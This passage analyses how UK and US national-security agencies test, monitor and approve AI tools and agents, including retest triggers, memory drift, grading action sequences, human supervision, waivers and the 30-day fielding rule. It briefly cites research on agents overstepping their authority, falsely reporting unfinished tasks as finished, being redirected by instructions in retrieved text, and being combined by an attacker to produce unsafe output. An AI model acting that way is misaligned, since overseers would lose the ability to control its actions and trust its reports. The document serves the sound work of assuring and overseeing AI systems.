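An agency that assesses its own purchase may, as an industry interviewee put it, mark its own homework favourably. Independent testers help with this, but they need the supplier's cooperation and the agency's clearance, and they have a reason to please the supplier if it pays them. Most of Powell and Oswald's interviewees did not consider independent oversight bodies essential to assurance, though some thought they deserved more attention if they had enough technical expertise.

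An agency's bargaining power depends on whether it can use another supplier. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The Pentagon can now more easily turn away a supplier that refuses a notice clause. But it also has eight sets of documents, rules and version changes to follow, and Kane and Chaudhry find that it has not expanded its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

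If a supplier still refuses and no rival product is suitable, the agency can limit the tool to work where the unchecked requirement matters less. For example, it might use a triage tool with an unknown training history to rank files from closed cases, and keep using keyword search for current ones.

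## How long does a verdict hold when the system changes or acts by itself?

Version 4.1 of the triage tool passed with its cut-off at 0.6, on reports from one three-month period. Suppose six months later the supplier offers version 4.2, a partner agency starts sending intercepted chat messages, and smugglers have begun to refer to their cargo as furniture. The agency has to decide how much of its evidence still applies.

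### Changes that call for a retest

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every result that depended on the model | The marked reports, the planted attacks and the count of refusals |
| New instructions or tools | How the model behaves and what it can reach | The same tests, plus every prohibition that a new tool could breach |
| New data, such as chat messages | Results for the new material | Freshly marked examples of it |
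| New adversary tactic | Resistance to attack, and results for reports that use the tactic | Attacks built on that tactic, and planted reports that use it |
| New use | Whether the requirement fits the job | Everything, against a new requirement |

Some evidence still holds after an update. The firewall stops version 4.2 from sending reports outside the network just as it stopped version 4.1, provided that nobody has altered the firewall. Checking whether a piece of evidence still holds is quick if the assurance case records which part of the system it depends on.

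Testers can do the first retest of a new version in an afternoon, because the panel has already marked 630 relevant reports. Version 4.2 passes if it catches at least 608 of them. Testers should also rerun version 4.1, because a model may not give the same answers twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on older OpenAI models in which the same version gave different answers when rerun in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases.

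Later retests take more work, because the marked reports go out of date and collecting another 630 takes about 190 analyst-shifts. Frequent retests also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck.

MITRE's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024) acknowledges that retesting after every model change may be expensive, infeasible or impractical. Yet the Ministry of Defence expects that some systems will need updates within minutes or hours, and the United States has set a deadline for adopting new models (covered in the next section). An agency that holds a model's weights can postpone retesting by keeping its current version, but it then misses the improvements in newer ones.

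A workable compromise is to run automated tests on every update, repeat the full test at intervals, and keep the old version ready. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) recommends that requirements include procedures for monitoring and replacing a model. If a programme has none, the paper recommends that testers ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live tests.

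It's hard to tell in advance which updates are minor. In an experiment reported in *Layered Mutability* (2026), a two-sentence edit to an agent's description of itself greatly changed the wording of its answers. Restoring the original description did not restore the original answers while the agent still had memories from the period of the edit. The paper cautions that any change of context can alter wording, and a differently worded answer may be just as good. But an agency should not skip the automated tests just because an edit is short.

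### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

An AI agent chooses its own sources and tools and may keep a memory, so its behaviour can change without an update. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such promises in command and control, the work of directing military forces.

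One study examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents to find what each assumes about the system under test, and included interviews with about a dozen experts. It found eight assumptions and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | What matters is a whole sequence of actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
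| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up, and the text it finds may contain instructions |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | Tools and further agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Evidence stays current until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software stays the same |
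| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another text that no specification describes |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent is hard to understand and may act faster than anyone can check |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an agent that reassigns military units. The agent might move a maintenance unit between support areas, or it might move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both are "reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class could easily miss the disastrous one.

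The study is a review of documents and included no experiments. It inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and what the methods require. The documents are public and come mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, so classified programmes or the unwritten skill of experienced testers may already address some of these weaknesses. The interviewees were chosen through personal contacts.

### A picture of the sea

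One of the study's scenarios involves an agent that maintains a shared picture of nearby ships for a group of warships. It combines radar, aircraft reports, underwater sensors and allied reports, and decides which source to query next. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent hands over the current picture and its own inferences, without separating those inferences from what the sensors observed.

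Suppose an underwater sensor picks up an engine and the agent notes "probably a trawler". Agents often summarise their memories to save space, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how repeated summaries can distort what an agent knows. After a few summaries, the note might read "trawler". The agent then treats the ship as identified and stops asking the patrol aircraft to look at it, so it never receives the observation that would correct the mistake.

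If the agent makes 20 inferences in each four-hour watch, gets one wrong and never corrects it, the picture will contain 42 errors after a week. A test that starts with an empty memory and lasts one watch would find only one. Nobody has changed the software, so the navy's records still show the same approved system, and nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory at every handover would preserve the tested configuration but would remove the continuity the navy bought the agent for.

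The navy could instead test the agent over a simulated week in which testers know the true identity of every ship. It could also require the agent to label each inference and record its source. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely seem to keep such records.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of models on the same scenarios with no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Biased memories made every model tested use its tools worse, even when they were only a small fraction of the memories retrieved. The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, so the tests show that memory can change how unchanged software behaves, but not how often this happens in service.

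The evidence on repeatability is more encouraging. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents overstep their authority during tasks with many steps, and ran each task four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in 83% to 86% of runs on average. If a fault recurs independently in 85% of runs, two runs will miss it only about 2% of the time. Four runs could still miss rare faults.

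Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment on combining models. Two models each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests, but an attacker who used them together obtained unsafe results 43% of the time. None of these experiments took place in command and control.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues respond to the first seven assumptions with ten claims that an assurance case might be able to support.

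| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a bounded role and context | Scenarios sampled from declared conditions | Opponents will push it outside those conditions |
| Testers can recognise a bad sequence of actions behind a good answer | Step-by-step grading | Cost, and unreliable automated judges |
| High-consequence actions must pass a rule check first | Software that blocks forbidden actions | Mission goals are too vague to write as rules |
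| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory | A steady average can hide wild results on single tasks |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays, and runs with altered memories | Logs show what the agent used, not what changed its behaviour |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on a mistake, in time | Tracing what the agent derived from each memory | Damage builds up before every copy is corrected |
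| Testers can measure and explain how a team of agents differs from its members | Tests of the whole team in several arrangements | The number of combinations |
| Testers can observe what agents pass to one another | Distorting messages and tracking the effects | The messages are free text |
| Testers can trace a team's failure to its origin and see how errors spread | Planting known faults | A well-formed message can still be wrong |
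| Testers can detect abilities or goals that arise only in the team | Monitoring the team's behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

For the ship agent, the sixth claim would mean that when an officer changes "trawler" to "warship", the correction also reaches the threat assessment and the message already sent to an ally. Testers could plant 20 wrong identities, correct them, and count how many remain anywhere in the system ten minutes later.

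Many of the proposed methods are recent and untested in military use, so the table is closer to a research plan than a set of approved procedures.

### Grading the sequence of actions

Suppose the triage agency replaces its tool with an agent that can look up names in other databases. If the agent searches a database that the agency's warrants do not cover and then correctly forwards a report, testers who check only the forwarded reports will count this as a success.

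Such faults are common in tests of office agents. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) found that grading only an agent's final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points across four systems, compared with grading that also covered the agent's actions and their effects. *AgentLens* (2026) applied a different standard to coding agents and classified 122 of 1,136 successful runs, or 10.7%, as lucky because the agent reached correct code through a weak process.

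A raw count of broken rules can exaggerate the problem. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, achieved a perfect outcome in 58 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. One frequent breach, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, may harm nobody. An agency should list serious breaches, such as an unlawful search, separately from minor ones.

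Ordinary software can check many rules against logs. *HINTBench* (2026) describes violations that such software might detect, including skipping a mandatory check before an irreversible action and continuing after a failed step as if it had succeeded. The grader in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's final claims with its recorded actions and the resulting state of the databases, so it can catch an agent that reports an unfinished job as finished. Because the same record always gets the same grade, testers can also add a rule later and regrade old runs.

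Comparing an agent's actions with one approved sequence is a poor method, because there are often several good ways to do a task. *DynSTEER* (2026) points out that this penalises legitimate alternatives. The ship agent might reasonably query the radar or the aircraft first. A better rule would require it to consult two independent sources, in any order, before it labels a ship hostile.

Other questions need interpretation, such as whether a search was relevant to the report. If the agent takes 40 steps on each of 630 reports, a reviewer who checks 200 steps a shift would need 126 shifts to review all 25,200. Testers may therefore use a language model as the judge. But Richard and colleagues cite research in which no model judge did well on every type of task, and rewording the marking instructions changed verdicts. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions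 raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

As a precaution, *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) shows its model judge the agent's actions but not its hidden reasoning, and uses fixed checks wherever the record is enough to answer the question. It counts only actions that the agent carried out, so an agency that also wants to know about blocked attempts would have to count those separately. *GroundEval* (2026) proposes a method without a model judge, which works only where testers can define the correct answer in advance.

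The judge's instructions affect the result too. *HINTBench* tells its judge to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. That makes sense for finding faults, but it would make a measured failure rate too high. Richard and colleagues think model judges are better suited to exploring results and choosing runs to examine more closely than to certifying a system.

Even perfect grading of every step would not show whether an agent's open-ended judgement was sound. If the ship agent moves a patrol aircraft from one contact to another, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent. The log looks the same in both cases, and there is no agreed test to distinguish them.

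### Limits, monitoring and gradual introduction

Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the mission envelope from automated driving, where developers declare the road, weather and speed conditions in which a car may drive itself. For the ship agent, the envelope might be a named area of sea, with radar and at least one aircraft reporting, and with the agent limited to an advisory role. Testers can sample scenarios from those conditions and report how much of the envelope they have covered. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) takes a similar approach with "task-based certifications".

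The method is harder to use at sea than on the road because an enemy may deliberately push the agent outside its envelope, for example by jamming the aircraft it depends on. The requirement should therefore include what the agent must do when it leaves the envelope, such as warning the officer within a minute, and testers should check that it does.

Inside the envelope, code can check each action before the agent carries it out, as with the airline's rule on cancellations. Such a check could stop the ship agent from deleting a contact without an officer's approval. Some researchers propose contracts that require an agent to follow a rule with at least a stated probability. An agent that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time and faces 1,000 relevant choices a day would break it about once a day. Such rules can't express a goal like "keep the picture accurate", so they protect against particular disasters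 but leave most of the agent's judgement untested.

Monitoring can cover some of the rest. For an agent, testers need to watch its behaviour as well as its inputs, such as how often it queries each sensor. An alarm that compares this week with last week will catch sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If the alarm goes off at a 10% fall and queries to the aircraft fall by 5% every week, they will halve in 14 weeks without setting it off. Testers therefore also need a fixed reference, such as a frozen copy of the approved system that periodically receives a sample of the same live inputs. If its picture differs from the fielded agent's, someone should find out why, though the fielded agent may be right because it remembers more.

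Monitoring individual memories is less developed. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a detector that scores each memory as an agent retrieves it and flags those likely to divert the agent. An agency would have to measure how many harmful memories the detector misses, as with any other safeguard.

Introducing a system gradually, as in the triage tool's operational tests, limits the damage while this evidence accumulates. The ship agent might first run in parallel while officers maintain the picture by hand, then advise them, and only later direct the aircraft itself. Each step is a new use with its own requirement.

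### Whether a person can supervise an agent

Officials often promise that a human will remain in control. According to Richard and colleagues, human control requires the operator to have an accurate idea of what the system is doing, the authority to intervene, and enough time. If an agent makes 60 recommendations an hour, one officer has one minute to review each. In a crisis, when mistakes matter most, it might make 240 an hour, leaving 15 seconds for each.

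In research on automation, more automation generally improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but people then take longer to notice failures and recover from them less well. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is reliable or that officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues advise recording which recommendations officers reject, and why.

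Testers can learn more by planting mistakes in an exercise. If 50 of the agent's 1,000 recommendations are planted mistakes and officers reject ten of them, they have caught a fifth. A requirement could demand that they catch 45. The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, already calls for testers to evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

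Richard and colleagues derive no claims for supervision. They explain that assessing it requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover, and a stable baseline for judging an operator's trust. This is a serious gap, since officials often offer human oversight to make up for weak evidence about the agent.

### Evidence with an expiry date and an owner

If a system can change without notice, its approval should expire unless someone renews it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

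*Manual 5000.101* requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and test plans must cover monitoring and the effect of new sensors, data feeds and threats. Test organisations must also support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These rules are sensible for agents, but the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and therefore agents built on language models.

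Richard and colleagues want an assigned owner and defined expiry conditions for whatever uncertainty testing leaves. For the triage tool, with invented details, such conditions might read:

> This approval covers version 4.1 for 180 days. It ends sooner if anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, if a new source supplies more than 5% of reports, or if the tool misses five or more of the 60 relevant reports in a weekly check. The head of analysis must then renew the approval on new evidence, restrict the tool or withdraw it.

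At its tested rate of about 97%, the tool would set off the weekly alarm by chance about twice a year. If its rate fell to 90%, the alarm would go off in about 73% of weeks, so the agency would probably know within a fortnight. At 94%, which breaches the requirement, the alarm would go off in only about 29% of weeks, and the breach could easily go unnoticed for a month or more. The expiry date limits how long a small decline can continue undetected.

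For this check, finding 60 relevant reports by pooling takes about 18 of the analysts' 70 weekly shifts. The agency could check monthly instead, but warnings would come later. Checking only the reports that the tool forwards would not work, because they include none of the relevant reports it missed.

Nobody has a good formula for setting the 180 days. Richard and colleagues regard calibration as a primary unresolved issue, meaning how much change should prompt a retest or a return to an earlier version. Until there is better evidence, the agency can start with a short period and lengthen it if successive checks find little change. It should also decide what happens if the head of analysis does nothing by day 180. The safest default is for the tool to stop and the office to return to the old keyword search, because otherwise a busy office can let the date pass and keep using the tool.

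## What do British and American rules require, and who may waive them?

Most British and American rules on testing AI for national security are internal policies, not laws. Ministers and senior officials wrote them and can change or waive them. The triage agency's duties therefore depend on its country, on whether it belongs to the defence ministry, and on whether anyone has authorised an exception.

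### British defence policy

The UK Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, as its principal policy framework for adopting AI. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. All ministry staff have to apply it at every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, planning tools, and language models used in human resources. It excludes search engines, as well as common office assistants when their output carries little risk. The policy could therefore exempt a general assistant that staff use to draft emails, but cover it once they use it to plan operations.

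The Ministry of Defence requires project teams to define performance targets for the operating conditions and to demonstrate that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. It sets no figure for the targets or the confidence level. A triage team could choose 95% or 80%, as long as the people who own the risk judge the evidence adequate. If the tool replaces an existing process, the team must also consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

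The ministry admits that the directive is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. It promised to review the directive at least every two years, with a review due by November 2026.

Other British documents have less force. The second part of JSP 936 is guidance. *JSP 936*, a resource page for a discussion tool made with Dstl, describes it as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the general public. The AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the Defence AI Centre published in early 2026, is also guidance, though the law firm Burges Salmon regards it as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

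The UK Ministry of Defence's January 2026 document on test and evaluation, *Future Advantage Through Evaluation*, is only a set of proposals. *Defence Test and Evaluation*, the page that introduces it, describes it as a foundation for consultation, shared "without prejudice or commitment".

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 is a plan for developing the AI assurance industry and places no duties on buyers. In it, the government promises a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Officials considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but decided the market was not mature enough. They excluded the certification of AI products from the work, so a buyer cannot expect the roadmap to produce a certificate for a triage tool.

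### The British intelligence agencies

MI6 and GCHQ answer to the Foreign Secretary and MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, so the defence directive does not bind them. It does cover intelligence staff who work inside the Ministry of Defence. In January 2024, the Turing Institute centre that published Powell and Oswald's study said that nobody had yet made a concrete proposal for the specific needs of national security bodies (CETaS, 2024). Powell and Oswald's framework was meant to fill that gap, but it is only a recommendation.

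The agencies still have to obey the law on warrants, surveillance and personal data. One interviewee told Karner and colleagues that national security bodies generally did AI assurance well. The public cannot tell whether the agencies have internal rules as detailed as the ministry's, or who may waive them.

### American directives, plans and statutes

In the AI Action Plan, a policy statement published in July 2025, the White House told several departments to produce an intelligence community standard on AI assurance. The standard was to come under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the existing directive on AI, and had not been written when Pistillo and Stix published their advice that October. It is not publicly clear whether officials have issued it since.

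The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is close to the definition of meeting a requirement used here, but "without failure" makes sense for the triage tool only if the required performance allows for some misses.

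The President also ordered these bodies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the bodies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An American agency that wants notice of every model change can cite this order if a supplier objects.

Later documents were to supply much of the detail. An updated directive on autonomous weapons, a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. An assurance strategy and standard testing methods were due by 3 October. Whether officials met these deadlines is not publicly clear. The White House must also review the strategy and methods before publication, and some of the methods may never be published.

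Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum neither says which office is responsible for assurance nor directs funding for it. They are right about the funding, but the President did assign named officials to write the strategy and the methods. He did not make any single office responsible for deciding whether a particular system is good enough.

INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, reports that the House and Senate armed services committees both wanted the Pentagon to set up cross-functional teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models. The committees proposed this in their versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Only the wording that Congress finally enacted binds the Pentagon, and officials cannot waive a statute as they can their own rules.

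The Pentagon's testing rules do not fully cover language models. Its manual on operational testing originally left out generative models. For developmental testing, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that formally approved policy "is not yet available" and refers testers to the guidebook and emerging guidance instead.

| Document | Status | Does it reach intelligence agencies? |
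|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 (UK, 2024) | Binding on defence staff | Only intelligence staff inside the ministry |
| JSP 936, Part 2, and the handbook (UK) | Guidance | Only intelligence staff inside the ministry |
| Test and evaluation document (UK, January 2026) | Proposals for consultation | No |
| Assurance roadmap (UK, September 2025) | Plan for an industry | It creates no duties for them |
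| Intelligence standard in the AI Action Plan (US, July 2025) | Called for; unclear whether issued | Yes, if issued |
| Pentagon AI strategy (US, January 2026) | Binding on the Pentagon | Only those inside the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency |
| NSPM-11 (US, June 2026) | Binding on the executive branch | Yes |
| Model assessment teams (US, fiscal 2026 act) | In both committees' versions; the enacted text decides | The committees addressed the Pentagon |

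### A study of the American software route

An American programme office must combine these policies with the ordinary rules for buying software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how well those rules work for AI. The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which has a planning phase followed by short cycles of development and release. Lugo and Davis invented two purchases, one of an AI system and one of conventional software, and traced both through the planning phase. For each document or decision required of the office, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support.

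The pathway covered modular design and general cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and handling declining performance. An office buying the triage tool would therefore find rules on protecting it from hackers, but might find none on planning for new slang among smugglers.

Other documents give guidance on some of these points. Lugo and Davis list 20 that an office may need, and all the AI-specific ones are supplementary. The pathway's core instruction dates from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Offices have to work out for themselves how the documents fit together, and they do so inconsistently. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway, with changes to the documents that programmes already write.

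The study relies on an imaginary programme and an interpretation of the rules, so it does not show how often real offices make mistakes. It also used the documents as they stood in November 2025, before the Pentagon's new strategy.

### Who decides, and who accepts the risk

The British Ministry of Defence bases the required level of approval on the residual risk. The directive calls this risk "ethical risk", but uses the term broadly, since reliability is one of its ethical principles.

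| Residual risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that will use the system, which may delegate the decision |

Teams must also refer some uses, such as weapons, for special attention. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. That officer must also be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy. Pentagon approval is therefore not enough for a British unit to adopt an American model, especially if the Pentagon waived some of the tests.

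Responsibility is more spread out in the United States. Under NSPM-11, commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for lawful use and civil liberties. Neither the President nor Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has named one official to approve every AI system. Before software runs on a Pentagon network, a senior official normally has to accept the security risk by granting an authorisation to operate. Hegseth wants parts of the Pentagon to accept one another's authorisations quickly, which would spare suppliers from repeating security checks. However, an authorisation does not show whether a triage tool finds the relevant reports.

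### How officials waive a rule

The British directive calls its form of waiver "tailoring". If a team cannot comply with a rule, it must assess and manage the added risk. Suppose a defence team wants a triage tool built on a commercial model. The directive requires the team to analyse the training data for unwanted bias, but the supplier will not reveal the data. The team can record that it cannot comply, test the finished tool for bias instead, and rate the remaining risk. If the rating rises from moderate to major, the decision moves up to a defence-wide body. The tailoring rule names no approver of its own, so this safeguard works only if the team rates the risk honestly.

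The American system is faster and more centralised. Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War, dated 9 January 2026, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules the department made for itself. If a statute causes the delay, the board can only escalate the problem. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are now "operational risks".

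If the board excuses the triage agency from an operational test, nobody knows whether the tool meets the requirement to catch 95% of relevant reports in service, and the responsible official has to accept that uncertainty along with the other risks. A good waiver would therefore state what remains unknown, who accepts that risk, which safeguard applies in the meantime, and when the waiver ends. For example, the agency might keep the keyword search running for 90 days while testers finish their work.

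Hegseth's strategy sets no time limit on the board's waivers and does not require anyone to publish them. The White House set stricter conditions on exceptions to NSPM-11's requirement that agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An exception may last at most a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. Meeting similar conditions for waived tests would take the board little time.

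### The 30-day rule

Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy requires only the ability to deploy a model in that time, and does not specify for which jobs. NSPM-11 requires only that the most advanced models be available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry describe both as stricter, with the strategy requiring adoption within 30 days and NSPM-11 imposing a one-month mandate.

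Thirty days is plenty of time to retest the model on the reports the triage agency has already marked, which takes an afternoon, but marking a fresh set would take nearly two-thirds of the ten analysts' shifts in that period. Testers also need time for planted attacks and trials with analysts. They would have more time if the supplier gave them the model before its public release, as some suppliers already do for the government's tests of dangerous capabilities.

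If each of its eight authorised suppliers released a model every three months, the Pentagon would have a new one to test about every 11 days. Suppose that none of the 32 models a year quite met the requirement, and each had a 5% chance of passing a fresh test by luck. The chance that at least one would pass during the year would be about 81%. An agency that must always be ready to adopt the newest model therefore needs stricter tests than one that changes models every few years.

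The rule could be harmless if agencies read it narrowly, installing each new model within 30 days but allowing it only for low-risk work and keeping the tested version for everything else. The danger is that speed becomes a criterion for choosing suppliers while test results do not. Hegseth did ask for measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on these measures. But usage is a poor measure of a triage tool, because analysts may use it every day without noticing that it discards reports in Russian.

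### The dispute over pace

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. The UK Ministry of Defence makes a similar argument in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter signed by the then Defence Secretary, John Healey, and senior military and civilian leaders. The letter argues that Britain will lose its operational advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. It cites Ukraine's experience and says that the abilities of AI models now double every four months.

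If that figure is right, a year of testing before each release would leave soldiers with a model that is three doublings behind. Testing also delays any benefit. In the earlier example, analysts using the keyword search put 60 relevant reports a day on the list for senior officials, and analysts using the tool put 86. Two more months of testing would keep 1,560 relevant reports off the list.

Old test rules also suit AI badly because they assume that a system stays fixed after approval. The Pentagon's developmental testing office calls fixed configurations "a thing of the past" and wants testing to continue after fielding. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

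They object that the Pentagon removed old rules without building the capacity to replace them. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it, so hasty fielding can slow real adoption. People may also trust a model too much because its recommendations are articulate and precise. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures may no longer describe the best models, but the wide range shows why a buyer has to test models on its own task.

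The stakes are much higher in targeting. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, according to Pentagon data that Kane and Chaudhry cite. They do not say how many relied on AI. At that scale, a fault that affected one strike in 100 would affect 130, and nobody could reverse them.

For a reversible use, an agency can compare the two risks. Suppose a faulty version of the triage tool would put only 30 relevant reports a day on the list, and nobody would notice for 180 days. Compared with the keyword search, the agency would lose 5,400 reports. Two months of testing would prevent this but cost 1,560 reports if the tool is good. If *p* is the chance that the tool is faulty, the two expected losses are equal when

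> 5,400 × p = 1,560 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 22%

The agency does better to field the tool at once if the chance of a fault is below 22%, or below 63% if monitoring would catch the fault within 30 days. Good monitoring therefore justifies faster fielding if mistakes can be undone and all reports matter equally. The calculation doesn't apply to a weapon, where a single mistake may kill people.

Advocates of speed are right that retesting everything before every update would leave forces with old models. Their argument is strongest for office work and for tools that run alongside an existing process, and weakest for targeting. It does not justify skipping a test that takes an afternoon. Faster fielding also requires more monitoring, and so more people to do it.

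Britain has so far promised speed but no equivalent waiver board. The letter's signatories want frontier models at every classification "as soon as possible". They also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Rapid evaluation may work for checks that every system needs, but somebody still has to write the requirement for each task. The ministry also has yet to develop the legal and ethical framework that the letter promises. CSIS argues that recent British reforms have made buying faster without necessarily addressing what is different about AI.

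### Results so far

Hegseth's strategy began with seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network for battle management and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models. Each project was to have one accountable leader, and its intended users were to give an initial demonstration within six months, by about 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported on 18 August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Agent Network launched in June, but the launch does not show that its users can do anything better.

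The missed deadline means that the public evidence does not yet show that removing barriers produced useful systems sooner. It does not settle the dispute, because it is unknown whether testing, technical trouble or something else delayed the projects, and some demonstrations may have taken place in secret.

Officials may know more than has been published, because the projects report monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, and some of the work appears only in classified annexes. The Barrier Removal Board does not seem to have published how many rules it has waived, for which systems, or whether any of those systems later failed. It could probably publish the number of waivers and the kinds of tests they covered without helping an adversary.
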